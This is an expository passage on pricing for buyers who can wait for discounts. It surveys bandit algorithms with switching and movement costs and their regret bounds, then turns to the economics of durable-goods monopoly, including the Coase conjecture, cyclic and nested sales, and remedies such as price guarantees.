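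The proof also relies on a worst-case sequence of buyers, which can differ for each algorithm. On any given sequence, a seller who happened to pick the better price on the first day and kept it would have no regret. But the adversary generates sequences at random in a way that gives every algorithm high regret on average, so each algorithm must do badly on at least one of them. In such a sequence, the revenue from both prices rises and falls together, as it might with the weather or the season, which hides a small, constant difference between them. Seasonal changes are common in real markets, but a seller would be unlucky to face a revenue gap of exactly the size that causes the most regret.

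When losses are i.i.d., the slow rate disappears. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues describe a learner that works in a few stages of rapidly increasing length. In each stage, it plays every remaining action in one block, then drops those that did clearly worse than the best. Over a million rounds, the first four stages last 1,000, about 32,000, 178,000 and 422,000 rounds, and the fifth takes the rest. With two actions, the learner switches at most ten times, and its regret is of order √(T log log log T), which is practically √T.

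A seller with two prices and i.i.d. buyers can use the same plan. Each price change affects revenue for only a few days, so ten changes in a million days cost almost nothing. A short list of prices again gives regret close to √T.

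## Algorithms that change prices rarely or in small steps

When buyers can wait, no algorithm can guarantee regret of lower order than T^(2/3), but some algorithms reach that rate. Feldman and colleagues do it by keeping each price for a long time, so the price rarely drops. Koren and colleagues change the price more often but mostly by small amounts, since the seller loses only a cent when a buyer waits for a price one cent lower.

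### One price per epoch

Feldman and colleagues' seller needs to know three numbers in advance: the number of days T, the number of prices n, and the longest time τ that any buyer can wait. The algorithm is a form of mini-batching, with one price for each epoch of B days:

1. Set B to τ^(2/3) × (n ln n)^(−1/3) × T^(1/3), rounded down. Start EXP3 with n prices and T/B rounds.
2. At the start of each epoch, let EXP3 draw one price.
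3. On each day of the epoch, publish that price for the day τ days ahead, and record the day's total revenue.
4. At the end of the epoch, discard the revenue from its first 2τ days. Add up the rest, divide by B, and report the result to EXP3 as the payoff of the price it drew.
5. When fewer than B days remain, keep publishing the last price.

Suppose a seller with a million days chooses between prices of 1/2 and 1, and buyers can wait one extra day. Then n ln n is about 1.39, and the epoch length B is 89 days. The second epoch covers days 90 to 178. EXP3 draws its price on day 90, but the price first applies on day 91 because the price for day 90 is already public. A buyer who arrives on day 90 may wait and buy on day 91. From day 92 on, every sale comes from a buyer who saw only the new price, so the seller reports the revenue from the epoch's last 87 days. Dividing that revenue by 89 understates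 the revenue from both prices in the same proportion, so it favors neither.

The million days contain about 11,200 epochs, so the price changes at most once every 89 days on average. Any other bandit algorithm with a similar guarantee could replace EXP3.

### Balancing learning against price changes

EXP3 plays one round per epoch, or T/B rounds, and Feldman and colleagues use a regret bound of 3√((T/B) × n ln n) for these rounds. Each round covers B days, so the total regret from learning is at most B times as large, or 3√(BTn ln n).

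Price changes cause extra loss because old prices can still affect revenue on the first 2τ days of each epoch. The proof bounds this loss by 4τ per epoch, or 4τT/B in total. A bound of 2τ per epoch would be enough, since a constant price earns at most 1 per day. The days left over after the last full epoch add at most B + 2τ to the loss.

Ignoring constants, the costs of learning and of price changes are equal when B^(3/2) = τ√(T/(n ln n)), which gives the epoch length in step 1. Each cost is then (τn ln n)^(1/3) × T^(2/3), and Feldman and colleagues bound the total by ten times this amount. For the seller with two prices, the terms are:

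| Source of regret | Formula | Amount for B = 89 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning which price is better | 3√(BTn ln n) | 33,300 |
| Days affected by old prices | 4τT/B | 44,900 |
| Days left at the end | B + 2τ | 91 |
| Total | | 78,400 |
| Bound as stated in the theorem | 10(τn ln n)^(1/3) × T^(2/3) | 111,500 |

The theorem's figure is higher because the factor of 10 rounds up the constants. The choice of B also does not account for these constants, and epochs of 172 days would lower the total in the table to about 69,800.

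The seller has to guess τ, and guessing too high is fairly safe. The bound grows with the cube root of τ, so planning for two weeks of waiting when nobody waits more than two days roughly doubles it. A seller who guesses too low mixes sales from different prices, and the proof no longer applies.

### What a worst-case bound leaves out

If no buyer could wait, the same EXP3 regret bound would be 3√(Tn ln n), or about 3,500. With a top price of $1, letting buyers wait a single day raises the bound from a third of a cent per buyer to 11 cents.

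Both figures are upper bounds on the loss for the least favorable stream of buyers, not forecasts, and their ratio need not equal the ratio of the actual losses. The proved lower bounds, such as the figure of about 10 for bandits with switching costs, are far below these upper bounds.

Most streams of buyers are also easier for the seller than the worst case, in which the revenue gap between the two prices is exactly the size that loses the seller the most revenue. When one action is better by a clear, steady margin Δ, a learner should be able to find it with few switches. *Better Best of Both Worlds Bounds for Bandits with Switching Costs* (Amir, Azov and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm that does so while keeping the T^(2/3) guarantee. The payoffs of both actions may drift, as long as the average difference between them stays the same.

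Their algorithm starts with Tsallis-INF, a successor to EXP3, and lets it change actions freely while counting the changes. Every change is to or from a worse action, and each round spent on a worse action adds at least the gap Δ to the expected regret. Tsallis-INF has low regret when the gap is large, so many changes suggest that the gap is small. If the count reaches K^(1/3) × T^(2/3), the algorithm switches to playing in blocks for the remaining rounds. With two actions and a million rounds, the limit is about 12,600 changes, and the blocks are about 80 rounds long.

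Ignoring constants, regret including switching costs is then about the smaller of (ln T)/Δ² and T^(2/3). For a million rounds and a gap of 10 cents, regret is about 1,400 instead of 10,000. With a gap below about 4 cents, the algorithm does no better than the worst-case rate. Amir and colleagues also prove that this is close to the best possible for two actions. Any algorithm with the T^(2/3) guarantee must lose about 1/Δ² on some stream with a gap of Δ, up to logarithmic factors.

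An earlier algorithm, Tsallis-Switch, plays in blocks from the start. According to *An Algorithm for Stochastic and Adversarial Bandits with Switching Costs* (2021), its regret for a steady gap is of order T^(1/3)/Δ. For a gap of 10 cents, this is slightly lower than Amir and colleagues' result at a million rounds, but at a billion rounds it is 10,000, compared with about 2,100 for theirs. Tsallis-Switch has the practical advantage of not needing to know T.

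In both papers, the learner pays a fee for each change and always sees the correct payoff. But when a seller faces window buyers, delayed purchases distort its records after each price drop. The seller would have to hold every price for more than 2τ days, even in the phase when Amir and colleagues' learner changes freely.

### Why a fine price list is expensive to search

Feldman and colleagues' bound grows with the number of prices, which is a problem for a seller who may choose any price between 0 and 1. Rounding to a list of k evenly spaced prices loses up to T/k in revenue, the same as when no buyer can wait. Searching the list with epochs loses about k^(1/3) × T^(2/3). The two losses are equal when k = T^(1/4), where each is about T^(3/4).

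Epochs treat all price changes alike, although a move from 50 to 51 cents does much less harm than a move from $1 to 50 cents. A buyer who waits for a price drop saves at most the size of the drop. Koren and colleagues therefore penalize the learner for the distance it moves rather than for each move. The table compares the two approaches for a million buyers who can wait one extra day, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

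| Prices on the list | Lost to rounding | Lost to searching with epochs | Lost to searching in small steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 21,500 | 10,000 |
| 32 | 31,300 | 31,700 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 46,400 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 31,600 |

Of these four lists, the one with a hundred prices is best under either approach. The seller's total loss is about 56,000 with epochs and about 20,000 with small steps. The loss with small steps is of order T^(2/3), the rate Kleinberg and Leighton proved for a continuum of prices when nobody can wait, so in this case waiting worsens the rate by at most logarithmic factors.

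A reviewer of Feldman and colleagues' paper thought that only upper and lower bounds that match in the number of prices could strengthen it. Koren and colleagues settled this point by showing that the bound need not depend on the number of prices, apart from logarithmic factors.

### Small steps on a tree

Koren and colleagues' Slowly Moving Bandit algorithm arranges the prices in a tree. For example, if there are eight prices, from 12.5 cents to $1 in equal steps, the tree splits them into the lower four and the upper four, then each four into two pairs, and each pair into single prices.

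After each round, the algorithm tosses a fair coin up to three times and stops at the first tails. The number of heads determines how much of the tree the algorithm may draw the next price from.

| Tosses | Chance | The next price comes from | Largest possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tails | 1/2 | the current price only | none |
| Heads, tails | 1/4 | the current pair | 12.5 cents |
| Heads, heads, tails | 1/8 | the current group of four | 37.5 cents |
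| Three heads | 1/8 | all eight prices | 87.5 cents |

The algorithm draws each price from the permitted group according to its current probabilities, so it often draws the same price again. With 128 prices, it draws from the whole list once in 128 rounds on average, and the price can move between the lower and upper halves of the list only in those rounds.

Going up one level roughly doubles the largest possible change and halves its probability. Each level therefore adds about 1/k to the average change per round, and the total movement over T rounds is of order (T/k) log k. Koren and colleagues consider this pattern desirable in its own right, because customers see frequent small adjustments and very few large ones.

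The tree exaggerates some distances. The prices 50 and 62.5 cents are neighbors, but they lie in different halves of the tree, so the tree distance between them is the same as between 12.5 cents and $1. The guarantee still holds because the benchmark is a fixed price, which never moves, so exaggerating distances can only make the bound on the seller's loss more conservative.

### Keeping the estimates honest

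EXP3 updates its probabilities after every round, and a poor result at one price makes every other pair on the list more likely. An algorithm that drew only from the current pair would therefore not choose prices according to those probabilities.

Koren and colleagues solve this by adding corrections to EXP3's loss estimates. When the coin tosses confine the algorithm to a pair, a correction cancels any shift of probability between pairs, so only the split within each pair changes. In the rarer rounds with more heads, corrections of the opposite sign make the shifts between pairs larger than they would be in EXP3. The corrections average to zero over the coin tosses.

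Some bias remains because the algorithm ignores a result when its current group has become very unlikely. The corrections also make the estimates noisier, by a factor of at most about 2 log₂ k. This raises the regret by a factor of log k, to order √(kT) log k.

The factor can be large in practice. For 128 prices and a million rounds, the learning part of the bound in Koren and colleagues' proof exceeds 200,000, even without movement costs. This is more than a fifth of the most the seller could earn, so the proof establishes the growth rate but gives a seller of this size only a weak guarantee.

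### Orders on arrival

To apply the algorithm to buyers who wait, Koren and colleagues divide the calendar into blocks of τ days, so that no buyer sees prices from more than two blocks. The seller then repeats three steps:

1. Record the revenue from one block.
2. Keep the same price for the next block, so that nobody in the recorded block could see a different price.
3. Draw a new price.

The seller tosses coins in advance to choose which blocks to record, on average a quarter of them. Because the choice is random, the recorded blocks are a fair sample of all blocks, whatever order the buyers arrive in. The regret is of order τ^(1/3) × T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

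This result depends on the seller learning of sales earlier than in Feldman and colleagues' model, where the seller learns of a sale only on the day the buyer pays. Koren and colleagues assume that each buyer places her order on the day she arrives, stating when she will buy and at what price, as in a shop that charges less for later delivery. Mashiah and colleagues use the same example to motivate *Learning Revenue Maximization using Posted Prices for Stochastic Strategic Patient Buyers*.

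An ordinary shop, whose customers come back when the price falls, could not use the algorithm unchanged, because delayed purchases from the previous block would be counted in the revenue it records for the current one. The T^(3/4) bound for epochs holds without early orders. Feldman and colleagues' lower bound holds under both kinds of feedback, so no algorithm can improve on T^(2/3) even with early orders.

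Charging the seller for the size of each price change also leaves out a benefit of price drops. A buyer who cannot afford today's price may buy after a drop, and Koren and colleagues do not count this revenue. The movement cost can therefore overstate the seller's loss.

### Other kinds of distance

*Multi-Armed Bandits with Metric Movement Costs* (Koren, Livni and Mansour, 2017) extends the method from prices on a line to any set of actions with distances between them. One example is an ice-cream vendor who chooses both a price and a place on the beach, and who incurs a movement cost for walking along the beach but not for changing the price.

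The regret depends on how many regions of a given width it takes to cover all the actions. Covering the prices from 0 to 1 takes about 1/w intervals of width w, so the number of intervals times their width is about 1 for any w. If k actions are all at distance 1 from each other, covering them takes k regions, and the product can reach about k. If C is the largest such product, the regret is of order C^(1/3) × T^(2/3) or √(kT), whichever is larger. Setting C to 1 gives the result for prices, and setting it to k gives the usual switching-cost result.

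A seller with two products chooses a point in a square instead of a point on a line. If payoffs change gradually with both prices, the regret is of order T^(3/4), the same as without movement costs. The regret then comes mainly from searching the larger space, and moving in small steps adds little.

### Learning more from each price change

A seller who keeps one price throughout each epoch learns little from a price change, because they compare the averages of whole epochs. If demand rises and falls over time, much of the difference between two epochs comes from their timing rather than their prices. *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (November 2026) shows that playing one action throughout each block is therefore not quite optimal.

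Its algorithm picks two candidate actions for each block and switches between them at a random time. It compares the average losses just before and just after the switch over windows of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more rounds, and gives each window equal weight. Rounds next to the switch belong to every window, so they count the most. Anything that raises or lowers both actions' losses together changes little between rounds close to the switch, so it largely cancels out in the comparison.

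The learner also makes detours, sometimes responding to a high loss by playing a newly drawn action for a few rounds before returning to the original one. High losses often come in runs, so these detours avoid enough loss to offset the error from holding one action for so long. The learner switches at most four times per block.

The improvement is a factor of order (log T)^(2/3) for a fixed number of actions. With two actions and a million rounds, that is about 5.6 if the constants are equal, which the paper does not establish. The result also corrects the claim that Tsallis-Switch was already optimal up to a constant, which relied on a version of the 2013 lower bound that omitted the logarithmic factor.

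Window buyers' delayed purchases distort the seller's records on the days next to a price drop, so the seller has to discard the rounds that the new algorithm weights most heavily. Records from the days around a price rise are not distorted, because nobody waits for a higher price.

Another way to speed up learning is to find out what would have happened at other prices. *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2026) shows that such information restores the √T rate for a learner who pays for each switch exactly when, in every pair of actions, at least one reveals the payoffs of both.

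Suppose a low price reveals what customers would have done at either price, perhaps because buyers answer a survey honestly at checkout, while a high price reveals nothing. The learner stays at the high price and, with a probability of about 1/√T per round, starts a trial of the low price. It continues the trial while the low price has earned more than the high price would have since the trial began. A trial that ends loses at most one round's payoff and requires two price switches, and over a million rounds the learner starts no more than about 1,000 trials. If the low price is permanently better, the learner takes about 1,000 rounds on average to start the trial that never ends. Regret is therefore of order 1,000 instead of 10,000.

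Sellers may be able to learn more about customers' values without a survey. Dai and colleagues study a seller who offers a menu, such as the product for $6 or a 50% chance of getting it for an average payment of $2. Customers with values above $8 take the sure purchase, those between $4 and $8 take the lottery, and the rest leave. The menu therefore divides customers into three groups, instead of the two that a posted price creates.

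For customers who cannot wait, offering a menu of two options instead of one lowers regret over a continuum of prices from order T^(2/3) to order √T, up to logarithmic factors, when values are i.i.d. A menu of three options achieves the same rate for arbitrary values. These results do not cover customers who wait, and a menu that changes every day would give them new reasons to wait.

### The best fixed price as a yardstick

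Feldman et al. and Koren et al. both measure regret against the best fixed price. Buyers' patience makes the seller's task harder but doesn't change this benchmark, because a fixed price earns the same however long buyers can wait.

When buyers are arbitrary, no seller can compete with a more ambitious benchmark, the best sequence of prices in hindsight. Suppose no buyer can wait, and each buyer's value is independently 1/2 or 1 with equal probability. Every strategy using these two prices earns 1/2 per buyer on average. The best sequence in hindsight matches each price to the buyer's value and earns 3/4, so the seller earns 1/4 less per buyer than the benchmark, however long it learns.

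Koren, Livni and Mansour contrast this with metrical task systems, a neighboring problem in which the player sees each round's costs before choosing where to move. Researchers on that problem do compare the player with the best sequence of moves. A seller, however, sees the result only after committing to a price.

The fixed-price benchmark can still be a low bar. Mashiah and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of buyer:

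| Value | Days she can buy | Pays at a fixed price of 2/3 | Pays when prices fall from 1 to 2/3 to 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1/3 | 3 | nothing | 1/3 |
| Average | | 4/9 | 2/3 |

The best fixed price earns 4/9 per buyer, and the falling prices earn 2/3. Over a million buyers, the difference is about 222,000, more than Feldman and colleagues' regret bound of about 187,500 for three prices and two days of waiting. A seller with no regret against the best fixed price could therefore be missing a third of the revenue available.

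Two features of the example favor falling prices. The buyers with the lowest values are the most patient, and each buyer in Mashiah and colleagues' model gets her own sequence of prices, starting on the day she arrives. With one public price per day, buyers who arrive on different days see different parts of the sequence, so the seller cannot charge everyone her full value this way.

When buyers' patience is independent of their value, a fixed price is often the best choice. Mashiah and colleagues prove this for i.i.d. buyers whose values satisfy a common condition called regularity, meaning that each additional share of customers served adds less revenue than the one before. The proof converts any pricing strategy into a single sale. The buyer states her value, and the seller draws a patience at random and works out what a buyer with that value and patience would have paid. Because patience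 and value are independent, the buyer gains nothing by lying. Roger Myerson proved in 1981 that no truthful sale of this kind earns more than the best posted price, so no sequence of prices can either.

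## The best price path when demand is known

A seller who already knows demand learns nothing from changing its price, so its only reason to do so is to earn more money. Economists began studying this problem in the 1970s, and their answers range from keeping one price forever to holding a sale every few days. The best choice depends largely on whether the seller can commit to future prices and on how buyers wait.

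### A seller that can commit

Nancy Stokey published the benchmark result in 1979. In her model, forward-looking buyers each want one unit, and their values don't change over time. The seller announces all its prices at the start and must keep to them. If the seller and the buyers discount the future at the same rate, the seller does best by charging the monopoly price at every date. *Intertemporal Price Discrimination with Stochastic Values* points out that this seller makes all its sales in the first instant, which is surprising because it could promise a price cut in the distant future.

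An example in *Foundation of Dynamic Monopoly and the Coase Conjecture* (Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson, 1985) shows why the distant price cut doesn't increase profit. In round numbers, 100 buyers value a product at $3 and another 100 value it at $1. Production costs nothing, and everyone values a dollar next period at 50 cents today (γ = 0.5). A constant price of $3 earns $300, and a constant price of $1 earns $200.

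Now suppose the seller promises to cut the price to $1 in the second period. A buyer with a value of $3 would gain $2 by waiting, which is worth $1 today, so she pays at most $2 in the first period. The seller earns $200 in the first period and $100 in the second, worth $250 in total today.

The $250 lies halfway between $300 and $200, and this is no coincidence. High-value buyers will pay up to (1 − γ) × $3 + γ × $1 in the first period. After adding the delayed sales, the seller's revenue is

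(1 − γ) × $300 + γ × $200,

which is a weighted average of what the two constant prices earn. An average can't beat the larger of the two. The argument extends to any number of values and dates.

### The Coase conjecture

The example assumed that the seller keeps its promises. Coase (1972), in *Durability and Monopoly*, asked what happens to a seller of a durable product who can't make binding ones. With the same 200 buyers, the argument runs as follows:

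1. The seller posts $3 and says that it will never lower the price.
2. If the high-value buyers believe this, all 100 of them buy. Only low-value buyers are left, and the seller can earn $100 by cutting the price to $1 or nothing by keeping its word. So it cuts.
3. The high-value buyers can work this out in advance. Buying at $3 gains them nothing, and waiting gains them $1 in today's money, so they wait.
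4. The highest price at which they all buy is $2. The seller charges $2, then $1, and earns $250.

The seller could try a higher price. Gul and colleagues show that at any price above $2 and up to $2.50, half of the high-value buyers accept. At $2.50, the seller takes in $125, and the remaining buyers would bring in $150 next period, which is worth $75 now. The total is $200, less than the $250 it could otherwise get.

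The loss grows as buyers become more patient. High-value buyers pay $2 when γ is 0.5, but only $1.20 when γ is 0.9 and $1.02 when it is 0.99. A seller who can change its price very often faces buyers with γ close to 1, because they lose almost nothing by waiting such a short time for the next price. The price then starts close to the lowest value any buyer places on the product. If that value is barely above the production cost, the price starts close to cost, and a monopolist earns almost no profit. Economists call this the Coase conjecture.

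Gul and colleagues imagine somebody selling mineral water at the spring, who can pump at no cost and change the price at will. This seller can't run down the demand curve in minutes and charge everybody nearly her full value, as one might expect, because each customer knows that the price will soon be low and waits for it.

How often the price can change makes a large difference. Suppose buyers' values are spread evenly between $0 and $10, and everybody discounts the future by 10% a day. Gul and colleagues analyse an equilibrium that Stokey found for this market. In it, the opening price is $10 × g/(1 + g), where g = √(1 − γ) and γ is the discount factor from one price change to the next. Revenue per buyer is half the opening price.

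| The seller can change the price | Opening price | Revenue per buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Never | $5.00 | $2.50 |
| Once a week | $4.19 | $2.10 |
| Once a day | $2.40 | $1.20 |
| Once an hour | $0.62 | $0.31 |
| Once a minute | $0.08 | $0.04 |

So the technology that lets a web shop reprice every minute would be worth paying to get rid of, at least in this model.

The conjecture depends on the model's assumptions about buyers and costs. Gul and colleagues prove it for buyers whose decisions depend only on the current price. Kahn (1986), in *The Durable Goods Monopolist and Consistency with Increasing Costs*, finds that when the cost of an extra unit rises with the pace of production, a seller who can't commit still produces more at every moment than one who can. That seller eventually serves everyone it would be efficient to serve, but too slowly, so the market is no longer efficient.

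### Adding new buyers every day

Stokey and Coase assume that all buyers are present at the start, but a shop gets new ones daily. In *Cyclic Pricing by a Durable Goods Monopolist*, Conlisk, Gerstner and Sobel (1984) let a new group of forward-looking buyers enter each period, some with high values and some with low. The seller usually charges a price just low enough for the new high-value buyers to buy at once. Low-value buyers accumulate, and every so often the seller drops the price far enough to sell to all of them.

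Suppose one buyer with a value of $10 and one with a value of $4 arrive each day, and γ is 0.9. The seller has charged $10 on the first day, and everyone expects it to keep doing so. On the second day, it can sell to the new high-value buyer for $10, or charge $4 and sell to her and two low-value buyers for a total of $12. The gain from cutting the price to $4 grows each day as low-value buyers accumulate. High-value buyers know that a sale is coming, so they wait for it unless the current price is low enough. They pay at most $5.63 three days before a sale at $4, $5.14 two days before and $4.60 the day before.

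New arrivals don't make sales profitable. Of two buyers who arrive k days before a sale, the high-value buyer pays $10 − $6 × 0.9^k on arrival, and the low-value buyer pays $4 after k days, worth $4 × 0.9^k on arrival. Together they bring in $10 − $2 × 0.9^k, which is always less than the $10 that a constant price of $10 earns from each pair. Stokey's argument applies to each day's arrivals separately, and the same constant price is best for all of them. Garrett's *Intertemporal Price Discrimination* (2016), not to be confused with the Besbes and Lobel paper, attributes this result to Conlisk and colleagues themselves. In their model, sales occur because the seller can't commit to future prices.

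Researchers dispute whether the sales would happen. *Cyclic Pricing by a Durable Goods Monopolist: Corrigendum* reanalyses the 1984 model and concludes that the seller either charges a single price forever or has no subgame-perfect equilibrium strategy. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the seller and the buyers would both want to follow their plans from any point onwards, whatever had happened before. Sobel (1991), in *Durable Goods Monopoly with Entry of New Consumers*, found that a similar model has many equilibria if everyone is patient enough, with almost any average profit up to the maximum. In the equilibria where nobody's strategy depends on history, though, the seller can't charge much more than the lowest value. The theory of a seller without commitment therefore predicts little about a market with a steady flow of customers.

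### Reasons for a committed seller to hold sales

From here to the discussion of remedies, this report considers only sellers that can keep to a price plan. Stokey's result fails for these sellers when high-value buyers are less patient than her assumptions allow.

Landsberger and Meilijson (1985), in *Intertemporal Price Discrimination and Sales Strategy under Incomplete Information*, show that varying the price is the best policy when buyers discount more heavily than the seller does. Suppose 100 buyers have a value of $3, 100 have a value of $1.50, and all have a discount factor γ of 0.5. A constant price of $3 or $1.50 earns $300. Charging $2.25 and then $1.50 also earns $300 if the seller's γ is 0.5. If the seller's γ is 0.9, the second-period sales are worth $135 instead of $75, and the falling prices earn $360.

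Buyers' values may also change. In Garrett's model, each buyer's value jumps at random between a low and a high level. Someone who wants a camera today may lose interest in photography before the sale, so she is willing to pay more now. For example, suppose a buyer doesn't mind waiting a day for a camera that will cost $4 tomorrow. She values it at $10 today, but there is an even chance that she will value it at only $4 tomorrow. Waiting is worth $3 to her on average, so she will pay up to $7 today. If her value were fixed at $10, she would pay only up to $4.

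For some parameters, Garrett's best price path falls gradually to a sale, jumps back up and repeats, even though total demand never changes. The chance that a low value will rise makes sales less attractive to the seller, since it gives low-value buyers a reason to wait too. Garrett offers the model as an explanation for the temporary discounts on many durable goods, and plots a large American chain's weekly prices for a blender from 2010 to 2012, which jumped between $39.99 and various lower prices. Unlike shop prices, the model's price falls gradually, and Garrett attributes this difference to factors the model omits, such as the cost of changing a price.

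### Window buyers and nested sales

A third reason is unequal patience, which Besbes and Lobel studied in 2015 with window buyers, who pay the lowest price in their window.

If all window buyers can wait equally long, a sale can't raise revenue. Buyers who arrive on the same day pay the same price or nothing, so each day's arrivals bring in at most what they would at the best constant price. A sale can raise revenue if the high-value buyers are in a hurry. Suppose three buyers arrive each day. The first has a value of $10 and can't wait, the second has a value of $6 and can wait one extra day, and the third has a value of $3 and can wait three extra days.

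| Prices, repeated | From the $10 buyers | From the $6 buyers | From the $3 buyers | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | nothing | nothing | $10 |
| $6 | $6 | $6 | nothing | $12 |
| $3 | $3 | $3 | $3 | $9 |
| $10, $6 | $8 | $6 | nothing | $14 |
| $10, $6, $10, $3 | $7.25 | $4.50 | $3 | $14.75 |

Alternating between $10 and $6 earns more than any constant price. Replacing every second $6 day with a $3 day earns even more, because the extra revenue from the $3 buyers exceeds the revenue lost on the other two groups. The last row is a small version of what Besbes and Lobel call nested sales, in which shallow, frequent discounts sit inside deeper, rarer ones. For longer horizons, the pattern can look like a fractal.

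Reversing a price cycle for window buyers does not change revenue, because each window then contains the same prices in the opposite order. The seller therefore has no reason to lower prices gradually towards a sale.

### Patient buyers and falling cycles

Patient buyers, who take the first price they find acceptable, are easier to exploit. Suppose three of them arrive each day with values of $10, $7 and $4, and all can stay for two extra days. The best constant price is $7, which earns $14 a day. Compare it with a cycle of $10, $7, $4:

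| Price on the day of arrival | Patient buyers pay | Window buyers pay |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 + $7 + $4 = $21 | 3 × $4 = $12 |
| $7 | $7 + $7 + $4 = $18 | 3 × $4 = $12 |
| $4 | 3 × $4 = $12 | 3 × $4 = $12 |
| Average per day | $17 | $12 |

With patient buyers, the same cycle earns 21% more than the best constant price, but with window buyers it earns 14% less. A retailer that mistakes one kind of buyer for the other could lose money on a sale even if it calculated the prices well.

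Liu and Cooper prove in *Optimal Dynamic Pricing with Patient Customers* that repeating cycles of falling prices are optimal if some buyers are impatient and the rest all have the same patience. Araman and Fayad report that, with K possible prices and τ days of waiting, the best cycle never needs to be longer than K + τ − 1 days, which is four days in the example. Qian and colleagues give tight bounds on cycle length and revenue when buyers are willing to wait a long time.

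The best price path is a cycle because everyone still waiting who would ever buy at one of the seller's prices does so when the lowest one comes round. The next day the seller faces the same situation as at the start of the last cycle, so whatever was best then is best again. Araman and Fayad point out that this argument fails if buyers' values change over time, because somebody who refuses the lowest price today may accept a higher one next week. They prove that cycles are still optimal in that case but can be far longer, and they construct an example in which prices rise over the best cycle.

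If buyers differ in patience, falling cycles may no longer be optimal. Lobel developed an efficient method for calculating the optimal prices for any mix of patience and value, and found what he calls incomplete cycles. Prices fall step by step, but some cycles return to the highest price before reaching the lowest. A moderately low price sells to most of the waiting buyers. Those with lower values keep waiting, and after a round or two there are enough of them to justify a lower price.

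Lobel's numerical example has 40 periods and buyers who can wait for up to 11 of them. Those who can wait for w extra periods have values spread evenly between 0 and 1/(w + 1), so the most patient buyers also have the lowest values on average.

| | Best fixed price | Best prices for window buyers | Best prices for patient buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest price | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Average price | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
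| Highest price | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Revenue | 1 | 1.17 | 1.35 |

The best fixed price, the benchmark for regret in bandit algorithms, earns much less here than the best price path. The size of the gain depends heavily on how the example links buyers' patience to their values. With window buyers, Lobel calls the lowest price a "vortex" because it draws in every buyer who can wait for it, so the seller uses it sparingly. By contrast, patient buyers with high values have already bought before the lowest price arrives, so the seller can offer deeper discounts. It charges lower prices on average, sells more, and earns more.

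### Limited stock

So far, a buyer who waits has always found the product still there, but limited stock may sell out first. Suppose a shop has one coat left, at $8 today and $5 tomorrow, and a buyer values it at $10. She gains $2 by buying today, or $5 by waiting if the coat is still there tomorrow, so she should wait only if the chance of that is above 40%.

The chance depends on other buyers, who are doing the same calculation. Aviv and Pazgal analysed such a market for seasonal goods in 2008. According to Araman and Fayad's summary, the customers in this model arrive at random, look ahead, and value the product less as the season goes on. The seller changes the price only once. Garrett describes later models in which the seller has a deadline and limited stock. In these models, the best price falls as the deadline approaches and jumps up whenever a unit sells, since the remaining units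 are then scarcer.

Optimal policies of this kind are hard to compute, and they depend on details of customers' patience that a seller rarely knows. Chen and Farias (2018), in *Robust Dynamic Pricing With Strategic Customers*, therefore propose a simpler policy. The seller sets prices as if customers never waited for a lower price, but under a restriction that rules out rapid discounting. This policy is guaranteed to earn a fixed fraction of the revenue of the best possible selling scheme, and the seller doesn't need to know how patient its customers are.

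Choi, Kwon and Min (2025), in *Dynamic Pricing of an Expiring Item under Strategic Buyers with Stochastic Arrival*, look at the extreme case of a single item that becomes worthless on a known date, such as a concert ticket for resale. The seller announces a price schedule that can fall but never rise. Buyers arrive at random with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, see the whole schedule, and don't mind waiting, since the concert is on the same night whenever they buy the ticket. The seller does mind, and loses a fixed amount of utility for each unit of time until the sale. The best schedule depends on the competition between buyers and on the seller's hurry:

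- When buyers are rare, a constant price is best. A lone buyer has almost no fear of losing the ticket, so if the schedule fell she would wait for its lowest point. The seller might as well have charged that price from the start and sold sooner.
- When buyers are plentiful, the best price falls in a straight line. Waiting is now so risky that everyone buys as soon as the price reaches her value. How steeply it falls depends only on how much the seller dislikes waiting.
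- When the seller is in no hurry, the price should stay high and drop sharply just before the deadline. The drop works like an auction, because by then many buyers have gathered and the one with the highest value moves first.

The first two are calculations for the extreme cases, which Choi and colleagues checked numerically. Between those extremes, the constant price performed well over a wide range of conditions.

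Having many buyers helps a seller who worries that customers will wait, but only because there is one ticket. Customers of an online shop with a full warehouse can wait without fear that another buyer will take the item.

### Ways to stop customers from waiting

Most remedies make up for the seller's inability to keep its promises. The most direct is to make price changes slow or impossible, for example by printing an annual catalogue. In the table of opening prices above, a seller that can reprice only once a week keeps 84% of the revenue that full commitment would bring. Renting also works, because customers who rent come back every month. The high-value customers never leave the market, so the seller isn't left with low-value ones whom it would be tempted to reach by cutting the price.

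Commitment can help customers too. Laiho and Salmi (2026), in *Coasian dynamics and endogenous learning*, study buyers who wait to read other people's reviews. Each buyer would rather someone else tried the product first, so sales are too few and too slow. Without reviews, the price would fall quickly and almost everyone would buy. Laiho and Salmi find that the problem is smaller when the seller can commit to future prices.

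A seller can also promise only that it will never cut the price, without committing to a full schedule. For the 200 buyers with values of $3 and $1, this promise is enough. Nobody gains by waiting when the price is $3, and the seller earns its $300. According to Garrett, two earlier models with changing values, by Andrew Biehl and Rahul Deb, also produce best price paths that never fall, because high later prices leave early buyers with less to gain from delay. The rule hurts a seller that has misjudged demand and started too high, because it cannot lower the price. A rule that prices may only fall, as in an end-of-season clearance, gives customers a reason to wait, since they know that later prices will be no higher. They buy early only if they are impatient or fear that the item will sell out. Such rules matter more for a seller that is still learning demand.

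Another remedy is a price guarantee, in which the seller promises to refund the difference to everyone who has already bought if it later cuts the price. Suppose the seller in the example posts $3 with this guarantee, and the 100 high-value buyers purchase. A cut to $1 would bring in $100 from the low-value buyers but require $200 in refunds, so the seller keeps the price at $3. The high-value buyers have no reason to wait, because they expect no cut and would get the refund if one came.

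The guarantee prevents exactly the cuts that a committed seller would want to prevent. With H high-value buyers and L low-value ones, a cut from $3 to $1 loses money if 2H is greater than L. A constant $3 beats a constant $1 when 3H is greater than H + L, which simplifies to the same condition. If there are enough low-value buyers that the condition fails, the seller should have charged $1 from the start.

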